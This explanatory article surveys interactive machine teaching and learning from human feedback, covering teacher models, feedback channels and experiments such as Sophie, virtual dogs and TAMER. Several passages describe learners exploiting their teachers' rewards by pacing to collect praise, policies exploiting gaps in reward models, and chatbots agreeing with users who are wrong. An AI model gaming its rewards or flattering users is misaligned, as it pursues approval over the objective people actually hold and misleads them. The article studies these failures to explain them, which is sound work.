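# Teaching Learning Machines by Interaction: How Human Feedback Shapes Behaviour and Where It Fails to Convey the Objective

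## What it means to teach a machine what you want

Interactive machine teaching means training a machine with a person's feedback while it learns. The person might praise an action, block it, demonstrate a better one, pick the better of two attempts or explain what should happen, and the machine changes how it acts afterwards. Engineers have used the approach on programs that play video games, on robot arms and, most visibly, on the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They use it when nobody can write down in advance a score for everything the machine might do. A recurring difficulty is that a machine can do everything its teacher wished during training without having learned the teacher's objective.

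A robot arm is learning to clear a kitchen table. Its owner trains it with two buttons, "good" and "bad". She presses "good" when the arm lifts a dirty plate into the dish rack, and "bad" when it leaves a cup on the table or sets a plate on the floor. She wants the dishes gone and her papers left where they are, but no paper is within the arm's reach during training. After two weeks, the arm clears all the dishes every evening and she has stopped pressing "bad".

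Then one evening she leaves a tax form next to her coffee cup. The training doesn't determine what the arm will do with it, because none of her presses were about paper. The rules "remove the dishes and leave the papers" and "remove whatever is on the table" would both have earned exactly the presses she gave, so the robot could have learned either one without misreading any of them.

The owner's true objective (the outcome she wants, including on evenings when she gives no feedback) is distinct from the signals she sends and from the behaviour that results. The three agree during the lessons, so people easily confuse them, but they can diverge in several ways. The owner might press "good" while looking at her phone and miss a chipped plate, in which case her signals misstate her objective. Or she might give so few presses that the arm never learns to handle cups. The tax form is a stranger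 case, because the behaviour departed from her objective even though her signals were accurate and the behaviour matched them.

"The training worked" can mean that the robot acts as its owner wishes in the kinds of situation that came up in training or, by a much stronger standard, that it chooses as she would want in situations that never came up. The weaker standard is often enough, as it is for an arm bolted down in a canteen where nobody ever brings paper. But evidence that a robot meets it does not show how the robot would treat the tax form. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) test for the stronger standard by moving the learner to environments that they held back from teaching. They also prove that even unlimited feedback inside a single environment can be consistent with several objectives.

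### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of the research uses the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect more numerical reward. A state is a situation, described fully enough to work out what can happen next, such as where the arm is and which objects are on the table. An action is something the arm can do in that state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance. A reward function assigns a number to every combination of state and action, such as +1 for putting a dish in the rack, −5 for moving a paper and 0 for anything else.

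The machine's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that follows the next action counts in full, and the same reward two steps later is multiplied by 0.81. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, so an arm would get no credit for shifting a glass to reach the plate behind it, since shifting the glass earns no reward by itself.

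In a textbook problem, an engineer supplies the reward function. When an owner teaches a machine at home, the reward function exists, if anywhere, in the owner's head. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that in many real problems, writing down a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. Engineers therefore usually estimate it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which engineers collect a person's judgements of the machine's behaviour, fit a reward model (a learned predictor of those judgements), and train the policy to score well with the reward model in place of the person. The procedure assumes that the person's desires are consistent with some reward function. The paper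 also lists a fundamental limit of this procedure, which is that the reward model learns from what people approve of, and a policy can exploit any difference between that and what is good.

The learner is the machine whose behaviour changes in response to what the human does. The teacher is the human who gives the feedback, whether or not she thinks of it as teaching. Someone who shoves a robot out of her way is a teacher if the robot learns from the shove.

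A press of a button does not come with its meaning attached, so the learner also needs a teacher model, an assumption about how the teacher's signals arise from her true objective. Does "bad" mean worse than doing nothing, or worse than she had hoped? Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a general recipe. Treat every signal as a choice from a set of options, translate each option into robot behaviour, and suppose that the person tends to choose the option with the higher reward:

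$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

In this formula $r(c)$ is the total reward of the behaviour that option $c$ stands for, the sum runs over all the options open to the person, and $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the better one. Suppose there are two options whose rewards differ by one unit. With $\beta = 0$ she tosses a coin, with $\beta = 1$ she picks the better option about 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 5$ more than 99%. The learner runs this backwards. A candidate reward function gains probability if it makes her actual choice likely and loses probability if it doesn't. (At the paperless table, "dishes only" and "everything" make each press equally likely, so neither ever gains on the other.)

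For praise and blame, Jeon and colleagues interpret "good" as a sign that the robot did at least as well as the person expected. But an owner who has grown used to a spotless table may start pressing "bad" for work that earned "good" in the first week, and a learner that assumes her expectations are fixed would wrongly conclude that she cares less about having the dishes cleared. The set of options is also often only implicit, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner that assumes the wrong set can infer the wrong reward.

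### Feedback channels

Ratings, such as the two buttons, require the least from a teacher. In this method, called evaluative feedback, the person watches the machine work and marks how good or bad an action was. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare such a teacher to a coach who could never match the athlete but whose comments are still useful. The learner receives a judgement of one action in one state, without the reason for it or a better alternative. For example, an owner who rates a plate on the floor "bad" may dislike broken plates or dirty floors, and the learner cannot tell which from the rating.

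A correction shows a learner what the person wants instead, as well as that something is wrong. Suppose a robot's owner catches its arm and steers it around a wine glass. Jeon and colleagues' method smoothly bends the rest of the planned movement to fit the push, then takes the push as evidence that the person prefers the bent path to the paths that other pushes would have produced. The learner can use this evidence later, with a different glass. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, a 2026 paper, extends the idea to a teacher who changes the scene, for example by sliding the glass aside and letting the arm continue.

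The bluntest correction is switching the robot off. Jeon and colleagues interpret this as a comparison too, in which the person preferred the robot standing still to whatever it was about to do. Some corrections convey very little. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates one scheme with a small grid containing lava pits. A human blocks every step into the lava, leaves the learner where it was and sends it a large penalty. The learner soon tries that step less often, but it receives no sign that a person intervened, so it can't distinguish the block from any other feature of the grid.

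In a demonstration, the owner clears the table herself while the robot records. The robot can then copy what she did in each state. Zhang and his co-authors illustrate copying with a small drone that learned to follow forest trails from cameras mounted on a hiker. Copying tends to degrade once small errors take the machine into states the demonstrator never visited. Alternatively, the robot can look for a reward function that would make the owner's actions the best available, then work out its own policy from that. This approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, is more likely to carry over to a new table, provided the inferred reward function is right.

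In a comparison, the teacher sees two attempts and picks the better one. How much the choice conveys depends on what the two attempts have in common. Jeon and colleagues describe a toy world where a robot crosses a room with a rug, and the unknown reward function has three parts: staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. The person compares a path over the rug with a path around it, and picks the second. That rules out every reward function in which walking on the rug is good, but it gives no information about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration in the same room does give information about the goal, because the person could have walked somewhere else.

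Larian and colleagues compared the channels in a simulated environment, measuring how large a range of reward functions remained possible after teaching. With five signals of each kind, demonstrations narrowed the range most and emergency stops least. With unlimited signals, comparisons narrowed it most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. A single demonstration indicates that one course of action is better than many alternatives, whereas comparisons can eventually rank any two courses of action, including ones that no sensible person would demonstrate. These results assume a teacher who never errs and a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features, so they indicate how much each channel could convey but not how much a tired owner would convey through it.

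Words can refer to things that aren't present, which the other channels can do only with props. The owner can say "leave my papers alone" on an evening when no papers are out. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) separates instructions, which name an action to take, from descriptions, which give information about the reward function. In its mushroom-picking task, a speaker who knows the true values either tells a listener to pick one of nine mushrooms or gives the value of one feature (blue is worth −2, for example). The paper simulates a nearly ideal speaker over all 84 possible patches of three mushrooms. When the listener had a single choice to make, instructions earned 1.75 on average, the highest score possible. Descriptions did better as the listener had to make more choices alone. An instruction to pick the spotted red mushroom is no use in a patch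 without it, so the simulated listener chose at random there.

The result favours telling a robot what matters over telling it what to do, at least if it will later work unsupervised. It also assumes, as Sumers and his co-authors state, that both sides already agree on what the words refer to. A robot learns nothing from the sentence if it does not connect "my papers" with a tax form under a saucer. People can also use language to comment on behaviour as it happens, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes from using it to state the task. One method of handling comments estimates the sentiment of a remark and treats it as evidence about the reward, which reduces the remark to something like a rating.

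Answers differ from the other kinds of feedback in that the learner chooses the topic. A robot could show a picture of an envelope and ask "should I move things like this?", and the answer would settle the matter. But the robot has a reason to ask only if it is already unsure about envelopes, and it won't be if all its candidate objectives treat paper as clutter.

People also give evidence of what they want without meaning to. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up by a front door, which somebody arranged and so probably wants left that way. A neat stack of papers at the far end of the table is similar, though weak, evidence for a learner that can use it. Recent systems tend to combine several kinds of feedback. For one set of grid-world tests, *MAVRL* (2026) used 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stop signals and one demonstration.

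### Shaping a learner and approving its decisions

A "human in the loop" may shape how a system learns, or may approve individual decisions of a system that has finished learning, as a clerk does when signing off each payment a program proposes. Only the person who shapes the learning is a teacher in the sense used here. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, divide a system's life into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and find people involved in all four phases. Teaching belongs to the learning phase, though a system may return to that phase after release. Teaching must change the system's policy. A safety driver who grabs the wheel may prevent an accident, but she teaches the car only if its software later learns from the episode.

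### Turing's child machine and Wiener's warning

The idea of teaching a machine is about as old as the computer. Turing (1950) suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, rather than trying to program an adult mind directly. He described a machine in which a punishment makes the events just before it less likely to recur and a reward makes them more likely. He reported teaching one such machine a few things, but thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

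Turing wrote that if rewards and punishments are the teacher's only means of communication, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed their number. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. In modern terms, $n$ presses of a two-way button can distinguish at most $2^n$ objectives. Twenty presses could in principle pick one objective out of a million, but only if each press halves the remaining candidates, and the hundredth "good" for a hundredth plate rules out almost nothing. Turing therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels, in particular a language in which to give the machine orders. He noted that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, and that a very large number of behaviours would probably satisfy the teacher. He welcomed this because it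 makes a satisfactory behaviour easier to find. For the owner of the table-clearing robot it is a problem, because many behaviours that earn a "good" may not be what the owner wants.

Ten years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that learning machines might pursue the wrong purpose. He had in mind machines such as a draughts program that could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory set to maximise output that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles, and a war-planning machine that learns from a game with badly chosen rules and wins on points at the cost of national survival. He argued that two parties who pursue a common purpose but communicate it incompletely should expect bad results. In his best-known sentence, he urged people to make certain that "the purpose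 put into the machine" is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

People who quote Wiener's warning usually leave out its condition, which is that we cannot effectively interfere with the machine once it has started, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably. A teacher who stays at the table and keeps correcting the machine can still interfere, and the case for continuous correction starts from there. But Wiener added that being able to stop a machine is not enough unless we also know that it needs stopping. The owner can press "bad" the moment the arm closes on her tax form only if she is in the room and looking.

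Studies of people as teachers can show what signals humans actually send. Training experiments can show that a learner behaves as intended in the situations where it was taught. Proofs can show what follows from their assumptions. Experiments in which the researchers set the true objective can measure how far the learned behaviour departs from it. Observations of systems in public use can show that a failure occurs outside the laboratory, but seldom exactly why.

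## Experiments on how people give feedback

Every teacher model is based on assumptions about how people give feedback, and researchers can test these by watching people teach. In most of the experiments described here, researchers chose the task, asked participants to teach it and recorded every reward and punishment. They could then compare the feedback people gave with what a learning algorithm would have needed.

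### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to train Sophie, a robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Her kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs straight in the oven, ended the attempt.

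Participants could send Sophie rewards but not instructions. While she worked, they dragged a mouse up for a positive reward or down for a negative one, anywhere between −1 and +1. They were told that if they clicked on an object as they did so, Sophie would take the message to be about that object, but her algorithm ignored the click. She used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error what return each action will bring in each state, and applied every reward to what had just happened.

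All but one of the participants taught Sophie the task, but many of them used rewards to show her what to do next. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards for the object she had last used. As an unambiguous case, Thomaz and her co-authors also looked at rewards for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of Sophie. Leaving an empty bowl on a shelf is no part of baking a cake, so such a reward must mean "pick this up next". Fifteen of the 18 participants gave rewards of this kind, although the instructions had described the signals as feedback. If Sophie had just put the spoon down in the wrong place, a reward meant to steer her towards the bowl taught her to put the spoon there again.

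Participants also gave more positive than negative rewards (69.8% were positive on average). Most did so even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Some said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. But Sophie did not visibly react to negative rewards, so people may have concluded that she was ignoring their criticism and stopped giving it. Thomaz and colleagues could not separate the two explanations with this design. Either way, an algorithm that treats the absence of a reward as neutral will overvalue mistakes that teachers are reluctant to punish.

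The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to tire and give less feedback. For many participants, it approached or passed one reward for every action. In interviews, people said they gave more once they realised that their rewards were working, which they often noticed only when Sophie started a fresh attempt and did much better. Over the same period, many stopped clicking on objects because they had worked out that it made no difference. The teachers were learning about Sophie while she learned from them, so the rewards they sent late in the session were based on a different understanding of her than those they sent at the start.

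### Reward as an incentive or as a message

When an owner gives a dog a biscuit for walking towards the house, she might be rewarding it or telling it where to go. A dog that treats the biscuit as a reward walks towards the house to get more biscuits, while a dog that treats it as information concludes that it should go to the house, and would do so without further biscuits. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, illustrate the second kind of learning with a toddler struggling to open a box. Her mother smiles and encourages her, then leaves the room, and the child keeps trying until the box opens. If the child had been trying in order to get smiles, she should have stopped when her mother left.

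Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, turned this distinction into two hypotheses about teachers. On the first, people design their rewards as incentives for a learner that will try to collect as much reward as it can. On the second, people use rewards as messages about which actions are correct, and expect the learner to interpret them. The paper describes a learner suited to each. The first maximises its return, as in the previous section. The second asks which policy the teacher is probably trying to teach:

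$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_{i} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is a candidate for the target policy, $h$ is the history of the lessons so far, and $f_i$ is the feedback the teacher gave when the learner took action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. The learner assigns probabilities to policies as Jeon and colleagues' learner does to reward functions, so a policy becomes more probable if the teacher praised the actions it recommends and scolded the others. The learner treats the biscuit only as evidence about the target policy.

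If the task is a single action, such as pressing a lever, the two learners end up doing the same thing. They can come apart when a task takes several steps, because of what computer scientists call a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain in reward. Suppose a dog is two steps from the house. Its owner pays +1 for a step forward, −0.5 for a step back and +1 for entering the house, which ends the lesson. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight in is worth

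$$1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$$

while stepping forward and back for ever is worth

$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.9^2 \times 1 - 0.9^3 \times 0.5 + \cdots = \frac{1 - 0.45}{1 - 0.81} \approx 2.9$$

The owner has praised every correct step and scolded every wrong one, yet a dog that maximises its return never goes in. A learner that interpreted her praise and scolding as messages would have understood what she wanted.

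An owner who thought in terms of incentives could fix this scheme by raising the penalty for a backward step above about 0.71, cutting the reward for a forward step below about 0.77, or raising the reward for entering the house above about 2.1. An engineer could also make the dog more short-sighted by lowering its discount factor below about 0.82, so that endless pacing is worth less than going in. But Ho and his co-authors point out that a learner that favours immediate rewards is also worse at extending what it has learned to later actions.

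### The virtual-dog experiments

Ho and colleagues could therefore test the hypotheses by checking whether people's rewards contain such loops. They recruited participants on Amazon's crdowdwork site Mechanical Turk to teach a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog started at the bottom left and had to reach a house at the top right by going up twice and then right twice, avoiding a garden that covered the four tiles at the bottom right.

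In Experiment 1a, 39 participants each saw 24 different dogs take one step each, covering every possible move on the grid. After each step, they rated it on a slider from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The researchers then looked for loops in each person's answers. One possible loop had six steps: up, up, right, two steps down through the garden, and left to the start. A teacher who only marks steps as right or wrong would reward four of them and punish two. On average, participants' ratings for the six steps added up to +1.20.

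Adding up slider settings assumes that the scale reflects how a dog would weigh a scolding against praise. To avoid that assumption, the researchers asked participants which sequences of feedback they thought a dog would enjoy. For example, 25 of the 39 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises to nothing. The researchers counted a loop that crossed the garden as a positive reward cycle only if the participant's answers implied that the dog would find its feedback positive overall. By this measure, 36 of the 39 produced at least one such cycle.

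Individual participants varied more than the paper's title suggests. Fifteen marked steps as right or wrong, as the message hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded the dog whenever it was on the path, even if it was walking away from the house, which neither hypothesis predicted. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or may have assumed that the dog thinks in terms of path and garden. Only five of the 16 had left the house out when describing the task beforehand, so simply misunderstanding the task doesn't explain the pattern.

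People might also think of shocks and biscuits as incentives but of scolding and praise as talk. Experiment 1b gave 40 people a scale with only physical treatment (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a scale with only words. Almost the same number produced a loop in each group, 36 with the physical scale and 35 with the verbal one.

In the second set of experiments, people taught one dog over several "game days". They believed their feedback affected the dog, but its improvement was scripted. On the last of eight days in Experiment 2a, the dog walked the six-step loop, and the 37 participants gave it +0.67 on average. In Experiment 2b, the dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row before walking the loop, and 41 participants gave it +0.19, too little to distinguish from zero. Their praise for ordinary correct steps had also declined by then, but not to zero. This is the best evidence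 in the paper for the incentive hypothesis, because someone managing incentives would also cut the rewards for intermediate steps. Ho and colleagues answer that such a person could have made the loop clearly unprofitable and would have done so much sooner.

In Experiment 3, people taught algorithms that actually learned from their feedback. It had three versions with 180 participants each, divided among six algorithms. Four algorithms maximised reward, two by planning ahead with a map of the grid and two by slower trial and error. The remaining two treated the feedback as messages and inferred the target policy. Participants had ten game days of at most ten steps each, and pressed one of five buttons after each step. In the first version, the dog made a random move a fifth of the time, and in the second it never did. In the third, the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to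 reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

In all three versions, participants taught every kind of learner to keep mostly to the path. But only the learners that interpreted feedback as messages consistently finished the task. The others tended to walk back and forth on the path, collecting praise. All six algorithms could learn the task, however, and eventually did when simulated teachers punished backward steps and walking in the garden, and gave a large reward only for entering the house.

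The human teachers did not arrive at such a scheme in ten days of watching the dog pace. They cut their rewards for intermediate steps no more for learners that exploited them than for learners that didn't. A pacing dog walks the right way half the time, and each of those steps looks worth rewarding. In the first version, the teachers even gave slightly more reward to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were among the best at exploiting it. Broadly, the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the worse it learned from the teachers, so a more capable learner of the same kind would make this problem worse.

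The results are strong evidence against the idea that people design incentives competently for a far-sighted learner. They don't settle whether people mean their rewards as messages, because some participants may have been trying to design incentives and doing it badly. A person can know that a dog would enjoy a sequence of treats without foreseeing that it will go looking for them. The researchers also didn't test what happens when people know that the learner will maximise its treats. In either case, the advice for anyone building a learner is not to treat the teacher's rewards as a quantity to maximise.

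The successful learners worked out which step was correct on each of nine tiles, but they may not have learned the teacher's objective either. The experiment gives no reason to think they would have walked around a new flowerbed planted across the path.

### Praise that depends on past behaviour

The fading praise in Experiment 2 suggests that people judge an action partly by what the learner did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this, again with crowdworkers and a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. Bad dogs cut straight across the green, alright dogs made an unnecessary detour around it, and good dogs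 took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog made the detour.

All participants therefore rated an identical first step, on a scale from −50 to +50. The mean rating was +9.8 when the dog had been bad, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good. For a learner that treats feedback as a fixed property of the action, these ratings would make the detour both good and bad.

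MacGlashan and colleagues interpret the feedback as a comment on whether the dog is doing better or worse than its current policy, and they based their learning algorithm, COACH, on that interpretation. The experiment partly supports it: only the "bad" group differed reliably from the other two, so the data show that people praise an improvement on bad behaviour. But if people rated only improvement, an alright dog repeating its usual detour should have scored around zero. Instead, it got the lowest mean of the three groups. Participants in the "alright" group may have been losing patience with a dog that wasn't learning, or judging the detour against the best route rather than the dog's usual one.

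As training went on, Sophie's teachers gave more feedback and the dogs' teachers gave weaker praise, but the two results are compatible. Sophie's teachers could stay silent and were still discovering that their rewards worked, so they gave more rewards while she was learning. The dogs' teachers had to respond to every step, and their praise weakened after the dog had mastered the task. In both cases the meaning of a reward depends on when it was given, and a learner that averages rewards over all of training loses that information.

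### Teaching while controlling

Participants in the dog experiments only had to give feedback, but someone who trains a prosthetic arm while wearing it also has to operate it. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017) studied a simplified version of this with 13 people and a simulated humanoid robot. The robot's right arm bent and straightened on a fixed schedule, and a learning algorithm had to learn to copy the movement with the left elbow. Participants flexed a wrist whenever the robot's right arm bent, and an armband detected the muscle activity, which gave the learner a cue. With the other hand, they could press a key for reward (+1) or punishment (−0.5). Each person tried giving the cue alone, feedback alone, and both together.

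The paper's results are weaker than its abstract, which suggests that people give less feedback when they must also control the robot. The number of key presses didn't differ significantly between the two conditions, and neither did the accuracy of the muscle signal or of the robot's elbow. Some participants did report that it was hard to concentrate on both giving feedback and controlling the robot. The task was a poor test of whether human feedback helps, because the learner also received an automatic reward for accuracy and learned the movement even when nobody pressed a key.

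People took about two thirds of a second to react to a change in the robot's arm and gave noticeably less feedback while reacting. They tended to wait until the arm was steady before resuming. Mathewson and Pilarski also saw two styles of teacher, one that pressed a key more than 400 times in a session of about five minutes and one that pressed much less often. A robot that expected evenly spaced feedback would get little of it during movements, when it had the most to learn from it.

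### What teachers believe about the learner

A teacher has to judge when the learner has understood, as well as judging its actions, because that is when she stops teaching. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) had people teach a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. For example, red cards might go in the first bin, blue cards in the second, and green cards in either. The teacher placed one card at a time, and the learner replied with a remark about what it believed so far. The teacher ended the session once she thought the learner knew the rule.

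Callaghan and his co-authors expected two habits to interfere with teaching. People tend to choose examples that match the rule they have in mind, so they keep sorting red and blue cards and neglect the cards that would rule out other possibilities, such as sorting by shape instead of colour. They also tend to hear what they expect in the learner's replies. A teacher with both habits can become sure that the learner has learned the rule while several rules still fit every card she has placed. The owner of the table-clearing robot was in this position when she stopped pressing "bad".

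One version of the learner kept a running estimate of what its teacher thought it had learned. When that estimate differed from what it had actually learned, it said so, for example by remarking that the teacher seemed to want it to know that the rule was about shape, but that the rule could still be about the cards' shading. Two other versions could remark only on their own uncertainty, though they sometimes made two remarks at once. Each of the 30 people in the analysis taught all three versions. With the first, people chose more informative cards, measured against the best card available at each point, and rated its remarks as more useful (3.62, against 3.14 for each of the others).

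The practical gains were small. The study found only weak evidence that people needed fewer cards or made fewer premature attempts to end the session, and no evidence that they finished sooner or felt more confident. Many participants said they could hardly tell the learners apart. Callaghan and colleagues attributed this partly to the simplicity of the task. Their result still suggests that people can teach a learner better when it reports what it has not yet learned. This learner could do that because its designers had given it the complete list of possible rules.

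### When people don't bother

Participants in an experiment give feedback because researchers ask them to, while chatbot users mostly don't give any. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained any feedback. Much of that feedback was as brief as "wrong".

To find out why, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used conversational agents for complicated work. They sorted the obstacles into four barriers:

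- **Common ground:** the agent loses track of the goal, and the user starts again or gives up.
- **Verifiability:** the user can't cheaply check whether an answer is true or whether the agent has taken a correction on board.
- **Communication:** the user knows that something is off but can't put it into words. "I can't phrase it so the model understands," as one of them put it.
- **Informativeness:** the agent does too much or too little, and the user replies with something like "try again".

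The less experienced users often didn't know that they could correct the agent. Several people also complained that it agreed with them when they were wrong. This behaviour is called sycophancy, and training on user ratings can encourage it.

The researchers then built an interface with tools to help people give better feedback, such as comments attached to a particular passage and a side panel where the agent asks what the user means. Twenty people used it for one writing task and ordinary ChatGPT for another. With the new tools, the share of feedback messages in which people said specifically what to change rose from 66% to 91%, and the share in which they referred to the goal rose from 32% to 58%. The average message more than doubled in length. But the messages did not become significantly clearer, and people rated the finished text about the same (3.91 out of 5 with the tools and 3.87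 without). Nine of the 20 still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback fell on them.

These users were steering a single conversation, and nothing in the study changed the underlying model. But developers also train language models on human feedback, and the interviews suggest that records of ordinary use don't distinguish a user who gives up and finishes the job herself from one who is satisfied, because neither leaves any feedback.

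### Crowdworkers, virtual dogs and other teachers

The experiments with virtual dogs can show that a pattern of feedback is common among people without special training, and how a given algorithm would respond to it. This is possible because the researchers supplied the objective and knew the correct step on every tile. For the same reason, the experiments reveal little about teachers whose own wishes are vague or change as they watch. The shocks also hurt no real dog, so the balance of praise and punishment on these scales may not carry over to teaching a real pet or a child.

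None of the studies set out to recruit expert teachers. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers have used simple positive and negative signals to teach animals to guide blind people and find mines at sea, so skilled teachers can evidently do better than the average crowdworker. But technical knowledge may not be enough, because according to Ho and colleagues, people who understand reinforcement learning also often create positive reward cycles by mistake.

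Real learners also differ from the simulated ones. Dogs and children are good at getting treats, yet people who teach this way still manage to train them. Ho and colleagues infer from this that dogs and children probably interpret feedback as communication. A real dog may instead get bored or tired of pacing, or want to be indoors, which would make the loop less attractive. The experiments left out such motives, and Ho and colleagues leave open whether parents set up reward cycles that their children learn to exploit.

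## Training agents in games and simulations with live human reward

A learner that adds up its teacher's praise can learn to pace outside the house it should have entered. Between 2008 and 2019, researchers designed learners with better models of the teacher and tested them mainly on small video games, where a person could teach the learner in minutes using two keys. TAMER treats each key press as a score to predict, policy shaping treats it as evidence that an action is right, and COACH treats it as a signal of whether the learner is doing better than usual. Developers of language models have since turned to having people compare finished answers instead. The older experiments remain useful because they are small enough to trace how a single key press changes the learner.

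### Predicting the teacher's next press

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, built a learner that predicts how its trainer would rate each available action and takes the one with the highest prediction. Their Tetris player describes the board with 22 numbers, such as the height of each column and the count of covered holes. For every place where the falling piece could land, it works out how those numbers would change, multiplies each change by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the predicted rating, $\hat H(s,a)$. If the trainer then presses a key, the player adjusts its weights:

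$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,\bigl(h - \hat H(s,a)\bigr)\,x_i$$

Here $h$ is the rating the trainer gave, $x_i$ is the change in the $i$-th number and $\alpha$ is a small step size. If she scolds a placement that leaves a hole, the weight on holes falls, which lowers the predicted rating for every other placement that would leave one, including on boards she has never seen. If she presses nothing, the weights stay the same, because she may be looking away or may be satisfied.

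The player never tries moves at random. It repeats a bad move until the trainer's negative feedback lowers that move's predicted reward below that of an alternative, and then it tries the alternative. This works only if the trainer knows that a better move exists, because the player will keep making a mediocre move if she is content with it.

TAMER also ignores future reward, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. An ordinary reinforcement learner has to look ahead because a game may award points long after the move that earned them. But a human trainer has already considered where a move leads when she rates it, so TAMER can judge the move by her rating alone. Ignoring future reward also gives the agent no reason to enter a positive reward cycle, where it would repeat a series of actions to collect more praise.

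In Tetris, less than one piece lands per second, so a press clearly refers to the last placement. In faster tasks, it is harder to tell which action a press refers to. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) also used Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb out. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, so Knox and Stone divided the credit for each press among recent actions according to the chance that the trainer meant each one. They assumed that the trainer's delay was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. An action that lasted from 0.45 to 0.30 seconds before the press covers 0.15 seconds of that 0.4-second range, so it gets 37.5% of the credit. The action before it gets the same share, and the action after it gets 25%. The most recent action gets none, because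 the trainer could not have reacted to it yet.

### A fast start and a low ceiling in Tetris

Nine people trained the Tetris player, four of whom had no background in computer science. Knox and Stone compared the results with published figures for programs that had learned from the game's score alone:

| Learner | Lines per game at game 3 | Best average | Games needed for best |
|---|---|---|---|
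| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The early lead is real but slightly overstated, because each trainer had already practised on two other players, and those games don't count towards the three. One version of the relational learner also reached about 42 lines by its third game, but its designers rejected it because its play then declined until it was worse than random.

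The genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER. Most trainers had stopped pressing keys by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could improve the player any further. Knox and Stone suspected that the learner was at fault rather than the trainers, because it changed its weights in small fixed steps and its simple weighted sum may not have been able to represent the ratings well. They were probably right, at least in part. Two years later, in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, they mentioned an improved version that scored "anecdotally five to ten times" higher, which would still be only a few hundred lines.

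The trainers could not tell whether their feedback or the algorithm was limiting the Tetris player's performance. Unlike Callaghan and colleagues' card-sorting learner, the player could not report what it had yet to learn, so the trainers could only watch it play another game.

The results in Mountain Car were less dramatic. On average, cars trained by 19 people beat a standard learner that Knox and Stone had tuned for quick results. They also beat one tuned for longer training over the first five attempts, and were about level with it after that. Results varied a good deal between trainers. The five best trainers produced cars that beat both standard learners, while the five worst produced cars that did somewhat worse than the one tuned for longer training.

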